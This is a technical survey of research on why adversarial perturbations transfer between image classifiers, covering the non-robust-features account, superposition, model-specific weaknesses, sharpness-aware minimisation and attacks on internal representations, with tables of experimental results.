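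A model can rely on fragile measurements of an image because ordinary training doesn't favor robust ones that predict the label equally well. For example, suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a spread of 1, and a second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a spread of 0.1. Both are equally predictive, but a change ten times smaller can erase the second. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this formally for two classes with Gaussian distributions. In their analysis, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distances that limit the attacker. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the data varied more in every direction than they do, so it gives less weight to measurements like the second.

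On this account, non-robust features are properties of the distribution the images come from. Classifiers trained on independent samples from that distribution therefore tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an attack that exploits them in one classifier tends to work on others.

### Learning from apparently mislabelled images

The main evidence for the feature account is an experiment in which a model learns to classify ordinary photographs from training images that all look mislabelled.

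1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training images with their correct labels.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, such as moving every class on by one, so that all the dogs get the same wrong target.
3. Perturb each image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class. To a person, the image still shows what it showed before.
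4. Replace the correct label with the target class. A perturbed dog now carries the label "frog", for example.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test it on unperturbed photographs that neither classifier has seen, scored with their correct labels.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images in the original experiment and this replication. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad groups.

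| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unperturbed images | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random targets, perturbed images | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong targets, perturbed images | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The new classifier must have learned from the perturbations, because the visible content of the training images can't explain scores above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so a classifier can't learn anything useful from it. With fixed targets, the visible object predicts the training label perfectly, but a classifier that relied on it would learn to call every dog a frog, for example, and would score zero on the test.

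This makes the result evidence about the data as well as about the first classifier. The patterns the new classifier learned from the perturbations helped it classify unperturbed photographs, so they must also occur in ordinary images, where they go with the correct class. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents in the first classifier's weights, the new classifier could still have learned to associate those accidents with the labels, but this would not have helped it classify unperturbed photographs.

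The same reasoning works in the linear illustration. Suppose we give each image a random label and shift every coordinate by 0.036 towards that label's average image. When the new classifier averages the images multiplied by their labels, the original content cancels out and $\mu$ remains. With fixed wrong labels, a shift of 0.036 only cancels the pattern already in the image, and a shift twice as large is needed to leave the new label's pattern at full strength. This is one reason to expect lower scores with fixed targets.

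The second classifier is in a sense copying the first, whose perturbations it was trained on, but this can raise its test score only if what it copies also applies to real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. This links the relabelling result directly to transfer, though it rests on only five architectures.

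A second objection is that the perturbations might add a trace of visible content from the target class. A follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that such traces could explain a small amount of the accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets, the visible content as a whole suggests the wrong answer, so the scores in the last row, though lower, are more convincing evidence.

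The fixed-target results are also less stable. The replication matched the random-target result almost exactly but fell ten points short with fixed targets. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) ran the fixed-target version twice and obtained 33.2% accuracy when the budget limited the total length of the perturbation and 23.7% when it limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255. In the second case, the new classifier gave 40.4% of test images the shifted label, which it would have learned from the visible objects, so it had learned more from those objects than from the perturbations. A model's preference for non-robust features thus seems to depend on the attack used to make its training images, but accuracy stayed well above 10% in every version.

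Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial perturbation uses non-robust features, and Nakkiran showed that a new classifier learns almost nothing about clean images from perturbations built not to transfer. Each test by Ilyas and colleagues also used images from only one dataset, so their experiment doesn't show that different image sources share the same non-robust features. If these features include traces of how a collection was assembled, attacks should transfer less well between collections, which fits the drop that Alecci and colleagues found between images from Bing and Google.

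### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

If two models use similar features, the sets of images that fool them should overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this overlap in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by counting directions of attack. They looked for as many perpendicular perturbations as possible that each raised the surrogate model's loss by a set amount.

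If each attack direction must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can be at right angles to each other (or as many as there are pixels, if that is fewer). For a cosine of 0.2, the limit is 25. A surrogate that fails even when a perturbation only loosely follows its gradient therefore has many separate directions of attack.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 such directions per image on the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time, so the shared weakness is a broad region, not a set of separate lines. The often-quoted figure of 25 didn't hold for a pair of convolutional networks, where the surrogate had about 15 directions and only about two transferred. The perturbations were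 also large. Their length was 5, which would change each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly.

The researchers then measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. They moved in a straight line from a test image towards an adversarial image, the nearest image of another class, or a random point, and noted where each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the test image. A perturbation that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the victim's too.

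Adversarial training moved the boundary less than one might expect. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the victim's boundary was a further 0.32 away without adversarial training and 0.63 away with it. A perturbation of length 5 easily covers either distance. (This was adversarial training as practised in early 2017, before Mądry and colleagues introduced the stronger version described earlier.)

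In their most direct test of whether shared weaknesses come from the data, they computed perturbations from the images themselves, without a surrogate. They averaged all the images of 3s and all the images of 7s, then moved each test image a distance of 4 along the difference between the two averages, away from its own class. This difference estimates the direction of $\mu$ in the linear illustration from real images.

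| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A perturbation made without using any model still considerably reduced the accuracy of all four. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this must happen, to some extent, when two conditions hold. The model's last layer must be aligned with the difference between the class averages in the model's internal representation, and a shift in the pixels must produce a similar shift in that representation. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition and was the most resistant. Digits also suit this attack unusually well, because they are centred and the average of many 3s still looks like a 3. In some of the perturbed images, the other digit was faintly visible.

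The same work shows that an attack doesn't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that their values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the class by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the class perfectly.

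After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but by different perturbations. Ordinary perturbations of the digit fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. The models no longer shared a weakness even though they had exactly the same training data, so two models must also pick out the same features to share one. Real datasets are not designed to separate models' weaknesses like this, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has a similar effect.

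### A theorem for any two accurate classifiers

The counterexample shows that perturbations computed on one model are not guaranteed to fool another. A single perturbation can still fool both, and combining the two models' perturbations produces one. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that, under certain assumptions, such shared perturbations always exist, whatever the classifiers' design or training data.

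The theorem assumes that a generator produces all the images from lists of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The generator must be smooth. In the simplest version, this means that two images are never further apart than $L$ times the distance between their lists. The two classifiers must disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the images, and neither may put too large a share of the images in any single class (at most about half). Then the share of images for which some perturbation of length $\eta$ or less changes both classifiers' answers is at least

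$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} - 2\delta$$

If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, a length of $2L$ is enough for at least 73% of images and a length of $3L$ for at least 88%.

The proof uses a property of Gaussian distributions. If a region contains at least half of the probability, almost every random point lies within two or three units of it, whatever the region's shape. The lists whose images neither classifier calls a dog form such a region, so almost every image that both call a dog is a short step from one that neither does. The step is short compared with the length of a typical list, which is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 for a list of 10,000 random numbers.

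The theorem shows only that a common perturbation exists. It gives no way to find one from a surrogate, and the two classifiers may give different wrong labels. Its bounds are also much larger than the perturbations that work in practice. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding bound for a single classifier guaranteed that a quarter of images can be misclassified with a perturbation no larger than a tenth of the image's own length. The perturbations that fooled two ordinary networks on a quarter of the images were about 500 times smaller. The theorem shows that accurate classifiers must share some errors if images come from a smooth generator of this kind, but it doesn't explain why they share errors under the tiny perturbations used in attacks.

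The theorem would also apply to people, who are classifiers in its sense. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people really do resist all small perturbations, then a smooth generator with very many dimensions can't be a correct description of natural images.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

The explanations so far attribute shared weaknesses to the data or to the geometry of the space of images, while a newer one attributes them to how networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations, and many researchers think it represents each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage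 and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial perturbations in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), with evidence from small artificial models, and other researchers have since developed and tested the idea.

Overlapping directions interfere. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then the network reads feature $j$ as

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

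The sum is the interference. If three features are spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each product $v_j \cdot v_i$ is −0.5, so strengthening one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. Natural images contain only a few features at a time, which keeps the interference small. But an attacker can slightly change many features at once, choosing each change so that its interference pushes the model towards the wrong class.

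*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task. The input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. The network must pass the list through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Since the correct answer can be calculated for any input, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer while the correct one stays the same. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

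The researchers then trained networks from different random starting points and tested perturbations made for one network on another. They varied only how the classes' inputs occurred together.

| How the inputs occur together | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Varies freely | 5% |
| In pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| In a cycle, each class with its neighbours | Nearly identical | 98% |

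A network arranges its features so that those that often appear together don't interfere with each other. When correlations are strong, few arrangements achieve this, so different networks end up with the same one. Without correlations, many arrangements work equally well, and a perturbation designed for a network with one arrangement has little effect on a network with another. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference, because only the angles between features matter.

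Unlike the feature account, the superposition account implies that two models can rely on the same features and still have different weaknesses. The networks in the first row all learned the same useful features, and the networks in this task were more than 95% accurate, yet perturbations hardly transferred. Ilyas and colleagues expected transfer to any classifier that uses the same non-robust features "in a similar manner", but didn't specify what makes the manner similar. In the superposition account, the manner is similar when the angles between the features are similar. Transfer between training sets should therefore depend on whether features occur together in the same way in both. The account also doesn't require fragile patterns in the data, since every input in the artificial task really is evidence for its class.

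The evidence from images is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores and found that the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without any narrow layer, so the effect doesn't require an artificial bottleneck. Networks with different random starting points also arranged the classes very similarly. But the transfer rates in the table come from the artificial task, where the networks differed in their random starting points, not in their training sets. The researchers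 conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weaknesses, not that it is necessary.

The two accounts may describe different parts of one process. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the new model in the relabelling experiment can learn from perturbed images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also connects the accounts. In small artificial models, adversarial training made the network represent fewer features, and the ones it dropped were exactly those that the experimenters had designed to be non-robust. Having fewer features to store reduced the need for superposition.

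### Are these features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features help predict labels but aren't much use for anything else. In their view, a real feature should help a model however it learns. They compared training on labels with three methods that use no labels: recognising altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing added noise.

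Li and colleagues made training images with a technique that Ilyas and colleagues had also introduced. It changes an unrelated image until a trained classifier's internal representation of it matches that of a chosen training image, then gives it the training image's label. If the classifier is an ordinary one, the changed image still looks like the unrelated image but carries non-robust features of the labeled class. If the classifier was adversarially trained, the changed image looks like the labeled class and contains mostly robust features. Li and colleagues trained networks on each kind of image with all four training methods, then tested how well a simple linear classifier could identify the class from the networks' learned representations. On CIFAR-10, the score for robust features was at least 0.791 times the score for natural images under every method, while the score for non-robust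 features fell to 0.307 times the natural score under the worst method.

Part of this gap is expected, because a method trained without labels will mostly represent what is visible in an image, and in the non-robust set the visible object is unrelated to the label. If such a method scores low, it ignored the faint pattern, but the pattern may still predict the class. "Real" is also a stricter standard here than "useful" was for Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features help a classifier trained on labels.

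Their transfer test gives stronger evidence. Perturbations transferred well between three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. If any learner would find the same non-robust features in the data, the training method should matter less. It seems more likely that the data contain many fragile patterns and that the training objective influences which ones a model learns. Models trained on different images would then share weaknesses partly because nearly all of them learned the same task.

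Li and colleagues also challenged Ilyas and colleagues' finding that ordinary training on the robust images produces a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that vulnerability lies in the data. Li and colleagues found that such classifiers had little robustness under AutoAttack and concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. In reply, Crawford and colleagues confirmed the gap but explained it differently. In their replication, a classifier trained on the robust images had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained classifier used to make those images. They then used the weaker classifier to make a new set of images by the same method, and these looked like the non-robust set. The classifier had apparently learned non-robust features, which the supposedly robust images must still have contained. On this reading, the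 failure shows how hard it is to remove non-robust features from a dataset and doesn't count against their role in adversarial weaknesses. The reply does not affect the finding about training methods.

In all of these accounts, models could share features that people can't recognise. In the linear illustration, the results depend on the length of $\mu$ and how evenly it is spread, so the signs of its 3,072 coordinates could form any arrangement. If the signs looked random, a person would see only static, but two classifiers with 10,000 training images each would still agree on them almost completely. Li and colleagues produced images of robust and non-robust features by starting from random noise. The robust ones resembled natural objects, while the non-robust ones still looked like noise.

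## Why do some attacks fail to transfer?

A perturbation that reverses patterns many models rely on should fool many models, but one that exploits a model-specific weakness, meaning an error in one trained model that similar models lack, should fool only that model. Some perturbations fail to transfer for simpler reasons, such as being only just large enough to fool their surrogate. But attackers can also build perturbations that fool one network almost every time and leave nearly identical networks unaffected.

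### Perturbations designed not to transfer

An ordinary targeted attack tends to pick up real evidence for the target class along the way. If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until a network labels it an aeroplane, the gradient may make the image slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran looked for perturbations without such evidence. For a network $f$ and $N$ other networks $f_1, \dots, f_N$ trained for the same task, the attack minimises

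$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term is low when $f$ predicts the target class $t$, and the second is low when the other networks still predict the correct label $y$. Nakkiran attacked one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The other networks were ten more ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the attack on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to create it.

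| Attack | Attacked network gives the target class | New network gives the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, total length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, same length | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nothing in the loss directly protected the new network, yet it almost never gave the target class. The ten networks evidently stood in for it well. Whatever weaknesses they shared with each other, it mostly shared too, and a perturbation that avoided theirs avoided its own. (The ordinary attack's 52.1% is far above the 4% at most that Liu and colleagues found for targeted attacks between ImageNet networks. Here the two networks had the same architecture and training images, and there were only ten classes.)

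Nakkiran then used these perturbations in the relabelling experiment, with a budget of 8/255 and every label shifted by one. The new classifier labelled only 2.5% of clean test images correctly, well below chance, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations were ordinary ones. It gave 75.9% of the images the shifted label, so it had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels. The perturbations contained almost nothing that helped it recognise ordinary photographs.

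Crawford and colleagues repeated this and also tried random targets. Accuracy was 7.8% with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones. Both are close to chance and far below the accuracy they got with ordinary perturbations.

### How a weakness can arise without fragile features

In a second demonstration, Nakkiran made a dataset that, on any reasonable view, has no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.1. One image in ten has the wrong label. A simple classifier that checks overall brightness can tell black from white even after an attacker has changed every pixel by 0.9.

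A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was far more fragile. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. To fit the wrong labels as well, it later had to give opposite answers to images that differed only in their noise, so its output had to change very steeply. Both the noise and the wrong labels were necessary for this fragility.

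Nakkiran did not test whether these perturbations transfer. Two networks trained on separate samples would have to memorise different mislabelled images, so their weaknesses would probably differ in detail. But both networks' outputs would change steeply with the input, and some of the same directions might fool both.

The wider conclusion was that standard attacks find features, but model-specific errors, or "bugs", are also abundant. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), from the team behind the feature account, accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They had claimed only that some perturbations use predictive features, so fixing a model's bugs will not by itself make it robust. They added that the failed relabelling experiment strengthens the link between features and transfer. Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transfer, and models trained on them learn hardly anything, which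 fits the trend across the five architectures in the original work.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues argued that if ordinary perturbations contained only slight traces of useful features, a classifier trained with fixed wrong targets would mostly learn from the visible objects. This part of the reply is less secure, because Nakkiran's classifier did learn more from the objects when the budget was 8/255 per pixel value.

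Nakkiran also considered Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has features that meet it. We can change any robust feature's value only on images that never occur but lie very close to images that do. The altered feature predicts labels exactly as well as before, but a small perturbation can now reverse it, so it meets the definition.

Gabriel Goh raised the related problem that a feature can mix a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that mixtures cannot explain the results of their experiment. If the features were mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, and a new classifier trained on the relabelled images would fail on clean ones. The new classifier did fairly well, so the perturbations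 must have contained something useful. The definition alone is too broad to identify fragile features that are useful in themselves, so the case for them rests on the relabelling results.

### Measuring how much of an attack is model-specific

Nakkiran showed that model-specific perturbations exist, not how often an ordinary attack produces one. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues checked how much each perturbation disturbed other networks of the same kind. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, attacked it, and compared it with four more ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds. Each perturbed image then received a score:

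$$S = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four comparison networks, $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the perturbed one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho_{y,y'}$ is the average distance between the outputs for two clean images, one from the original class $y$ and one from the class $y'$ that the attack produced. Dividing by it corrects for confident networks giving larger distances for any pair of classes.

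Suppose the comparison networks' outputs for a clean dog and a clean frog are typically 0.8 apart. If a perturbation makes the attacked network classify a dog as a frog but moves the comparison networks' output by only 0.04, its score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moves their output about as far as replacing the dog with a real frog would.

The researchers used a 100-step targeted attack and scored only the perturbations that changed the attacked network's answer. The last column of the table is a rough conversion of these scores to all test images, for which they counted every image that the network got wrong under attack as a successful attack.

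| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring under 0.05 | Such attacks per 100 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 17 |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 31 |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 10 |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

About half of the successful attacks were largely model-specific at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255, the most common budget in robustness research. The share of model-specific successes shrank between 1/255 and 3/255 even though their number nearly doubled, because other successes increased faster.

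The results on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, follow the same pattern. With an ordinary ResNet-18, the share of successful attacks scoring under 0.05 fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

Crawford and colleagues concluded that model-specific weaknesses often take a smaller perturbation to exploit than predictive features do, but that gradient attacks tend to exploit predictive features when the perturbation budget is large enough. They suggest that gradient attacks do this because predictive features affect the loss most during training, and so also dominate its gradient.

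Despite the result in the last row, model-specific weaknesses still exist at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack used that budget and succeeded on 98.6% of images while barely transferring. But an ordinary attack isn't limited to exploiting these weaknesses. It keeps pushing towards the target class after the attacked network is fooled, using whatever budget remains. A perturbation could therefore fool its own network through a model-specific error, then alter a shared feature and end with a high score.

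### Do model-specific perturbations survive a small rotation?

Crawford and colleagues also ran a test whose outcome does not depend on the four comparison networks. During training, their program randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and varied their colours. This common technique, called data augmentation, makes a network more likely to rely on patterns that survive such changes. A perturbation that uses those patterns should also survive the changes.

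The researchers made two sets of targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255, one with an ordinary attack and one with Nakkiran's method. They then applied the same random changes to the perturbed images.

| Perturbations | Target label before the changes | Target label after | Original label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

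Under augmentation, the ordinary perturbations nearly always kept working, while the non-transferring ones usually failed and the attacked network returned to the correct answer. This is good evidence that the two sets exploit different things, and observing it requires only the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues note that stability under augmentation could serve as a measure, although it would depend heavily on which augmentations the training used and how strong they were.

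A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that Nakkiran's perturbations push images only just across the attacked network's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance would undo them. The method has to satisfy ten or so networks at once (four here), which leaves less of the budget for fooling the attacked one. A fairer comparison would match the two sets of perturbations on the attacked network's confidence in the target label.

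### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A perturbation that stops working after a tiny rotation presumably sits in a narrow dip in the loss. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target label along two random directions around some perturbed images. They found sharp minima around low-scoring perturbations, while the loss around high-scoring ones curved about as gently as it does around natural images.

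This suggested a connection with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that tries to avoid sharp minima. It resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\| \le r} L(\theta + v, x, y)\Big]$$

At each update, the program finds a small change $v$ to the weights, of length at most $r$, that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the changed weights, then applies that gradient to the original weights. This produces a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The method was designed to improve accuracy on clean images, not robustness.

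Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that sharpness-aware minimization improves robustness. On CIFAR-10, under a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 37.9% with ordinary training to 56.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. Adversarial training reached 81.8% robust accuracy but cut clean accuracy to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to networks relying more on robust features. They proved this for a linear classifier with one robust feature and many fragile ones. For small weight changes of size $r$, the robust feature's relative weight grows by a factor of about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}r^2$, or only 6% when $r$ is 0.3.

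Crawford and colleagues gave a different explanation. In their CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness-aware minimisation cut the share of successful attacks scoring under 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2% at 1/255 and from 32.3% to 8.0% at 3/255. On SVHN it cut the share to zero at every budget they tested. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. By the same rough conversion, model-specific perturbations fooled about 17 of every 100 test images after ordinary training and about 2 after sharpness-aware minimisation. The number fooled by all other successful attacks rose from about 16 to 19. By this estimate, the drop in model-specific errors accounts for the entire gain in accuracy.

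They also measured the features directly, by looking for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network under test. They used gradients from the comparison networks so that the attack would exploit shared features. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation's average length was 0.38 after ordinary training, 0.38 after sharpness-aware minimisation and 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN, the figures were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. If sharpness-aware minimisation had taught networks to use more robust features, its figures should have been higher than those for ordinary training. These measurements are better evidence about deep networks than Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which may well be correct for its linear model.

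Adversarial training, by contrast, seems to help against both kinds of weakness. It made successful attacks of all kinds rarer at small budgets. Crawford and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as strikingly resistant to model-specific errors. Their SVHN results support this, with 3.9% of successful attacks at 8/255 scoring under 0.05. But on CIFAR-10 the share was 26.1% at 8/255 and 18.1% at 16/255, so model-specific attacks were still common among those that succeeded.

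It is less clear whether sharpness itself causes the model-specific errors. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025) derives a formula for how sharply the loss responds to changes in a network's last layer of weights. One factor in the formula is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$. With two classes, this factor is 0.5 when each gets 50%, but only 0.02 when they get 99% and 1%. Sharpness therefore falls as the network becomes more confident, whether or not its prediction is correct.

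Walter and colleagues followed attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 step by step. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero in a region where the network was confidently wrong. The loss may therefore change gently around high-scoring perturbations only because those attacks ended deep inside the wrong class, and low-scoring perturbations may sit in sharp minima only because theirs ended near the boundary. The comparison is indirect, because Walter and colleagues measured sharpness with respect to the network's weights, while Crawford and colleagues plotted it with respect to the image's pixels.

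Walter and colleagues also flattened the loss without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant. This multiplies every class score by the same number, so the highest score stays the highest and every perturbation that fooled the network before still fools it. To remove model-specific errors, sharpness-aware minimisation must therefore do more than flatten the loss in this sense.

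### Can transfer identify the features behind an attack?

Crawford and colleagues' score assumes that a perturbation changed features of the data if it disturbs networks trained from other random seeds, and that it exploited an error in one network if it doesn't. Because the score uses transfer to identify attacks that use data features, it can't also be evidence that such attacks transfer. Support for the assumption has to come from outside the score, which is the purpose of the relabelling and augmentation tests. Both tests compared ordinary perturbations with ones deliberately built not to transfer, so they provide little evidence about the many perturbations with scores in between. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuous spectrum, not two separate groups.

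The comparison networks are also very similar to the attacked one, since all five learned from the same images, including any accidental patterns in them. In the linear illustration given earlier, classifiers trained on different samples shared only the true pattern $\mu$. Two trained on the same sample would have identical weights, including the noise. A perturbation aimed entirely at that noise would fool both and receive a high score, even though the noise doesn't help classify new images. Comparison networks trained on separate samples would show whether a perturbation depends on such noise. The problem is probably milder with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the relabelling results show that ordinary perturbations contain patterns that help classify unseen photographs.

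Using models with the same architecture creates a similar difficulty. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmood and colleagues that attacks transfer strongly within a family of architectures but weakly between families, for example from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Some perturbations that disturb four ResNet-50s may therefore exploit something particular to ResNets. The score would count these as effects of the data, so it probably underestimates how much of an attack depends on the model, including its architecture.

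The score can also be wrong in the other direction, making a genuine feature look like a bug. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, showed that networks with the same architecture, settings and training data can still disagree about individual new examples, even when the data and networks are very simple. If one network learns a genuine but obscure feature that the other four miss, a perturbation of that feature will score low. Crawford and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly because earlier work had found that their decision boundaries vary little between seeds, but they warn that this may not hold where training runs differ a lot in performance.

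Finally, the score measures only how far the comparison networks' outputs moved, so a perturbation that makes the attacked network answer "frog" and the others answer "cat" may still score close to 1. A low score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a perturbation is specific to one network among its near-copies. A high score shows that the perturbation affected all five networks, but not whether they made the same mistake, or whether what they share is a feature of the data, a bias of their architecture or an accident of their training set.

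### Changing the representation instead of the image

All the perturbations so far change pixels. An attacker with full access to a network can also change its internal representation of the image, meaning the activations inside the network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that attacks on these representations usually fail to transfer, even between networks that give the same answer for every possible image.

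Suppose, for example, that a network summarises each image in two numbers and bases its answer on the first. A second network is identical except that it stores the two numbers in the opposite order and bases its answer on the second, so any change to the image affects both answers equally. But an attack that adds 1 to the first number inside each network changes only the first network's answer.

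More generally, let a network compute a score $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$ holds the weights that read it. Let a second network use a rotated representation, $Q^\top\phi(x)$, and equally rotated weights, $Q^\top w$. The rotations cancel:

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^\top \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks therefore compute the same function, and a perturbation $\delta$ added to the image gives $f(x+\delta)$ in both. If the attacker instead adds a list $d$ to the activations, the first network's score changes by $w \cdot d$ and the second's by $w \cdot Qd$. The most damaging $d$ of a given length points along $w$. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is then

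$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 512 activations, the effect on the second network is typically about 4% as large as on the first, and half the time it pushes the score the opposite way. The chance that even a fifth of the effect carries over is less than one in 10,000.

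In an experiment with ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, researchers computed universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to every image. As expected, perturbations added to the pixels transferred to the other networks with little or no loss of effectiveness, while those added to the activations worked only on the network they were computed for, whichever layer the attack changed. The high rates for pixels probably overstate how well ordinary attacks transfer, because a perturbation that has to work on every image can't rely much on a quirk near one of them. The researchers also found that representation attacks failed to transfer between ImageNet classifiers and between language models, and that attacks on the images given to vision-language models failed to transfer unless the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

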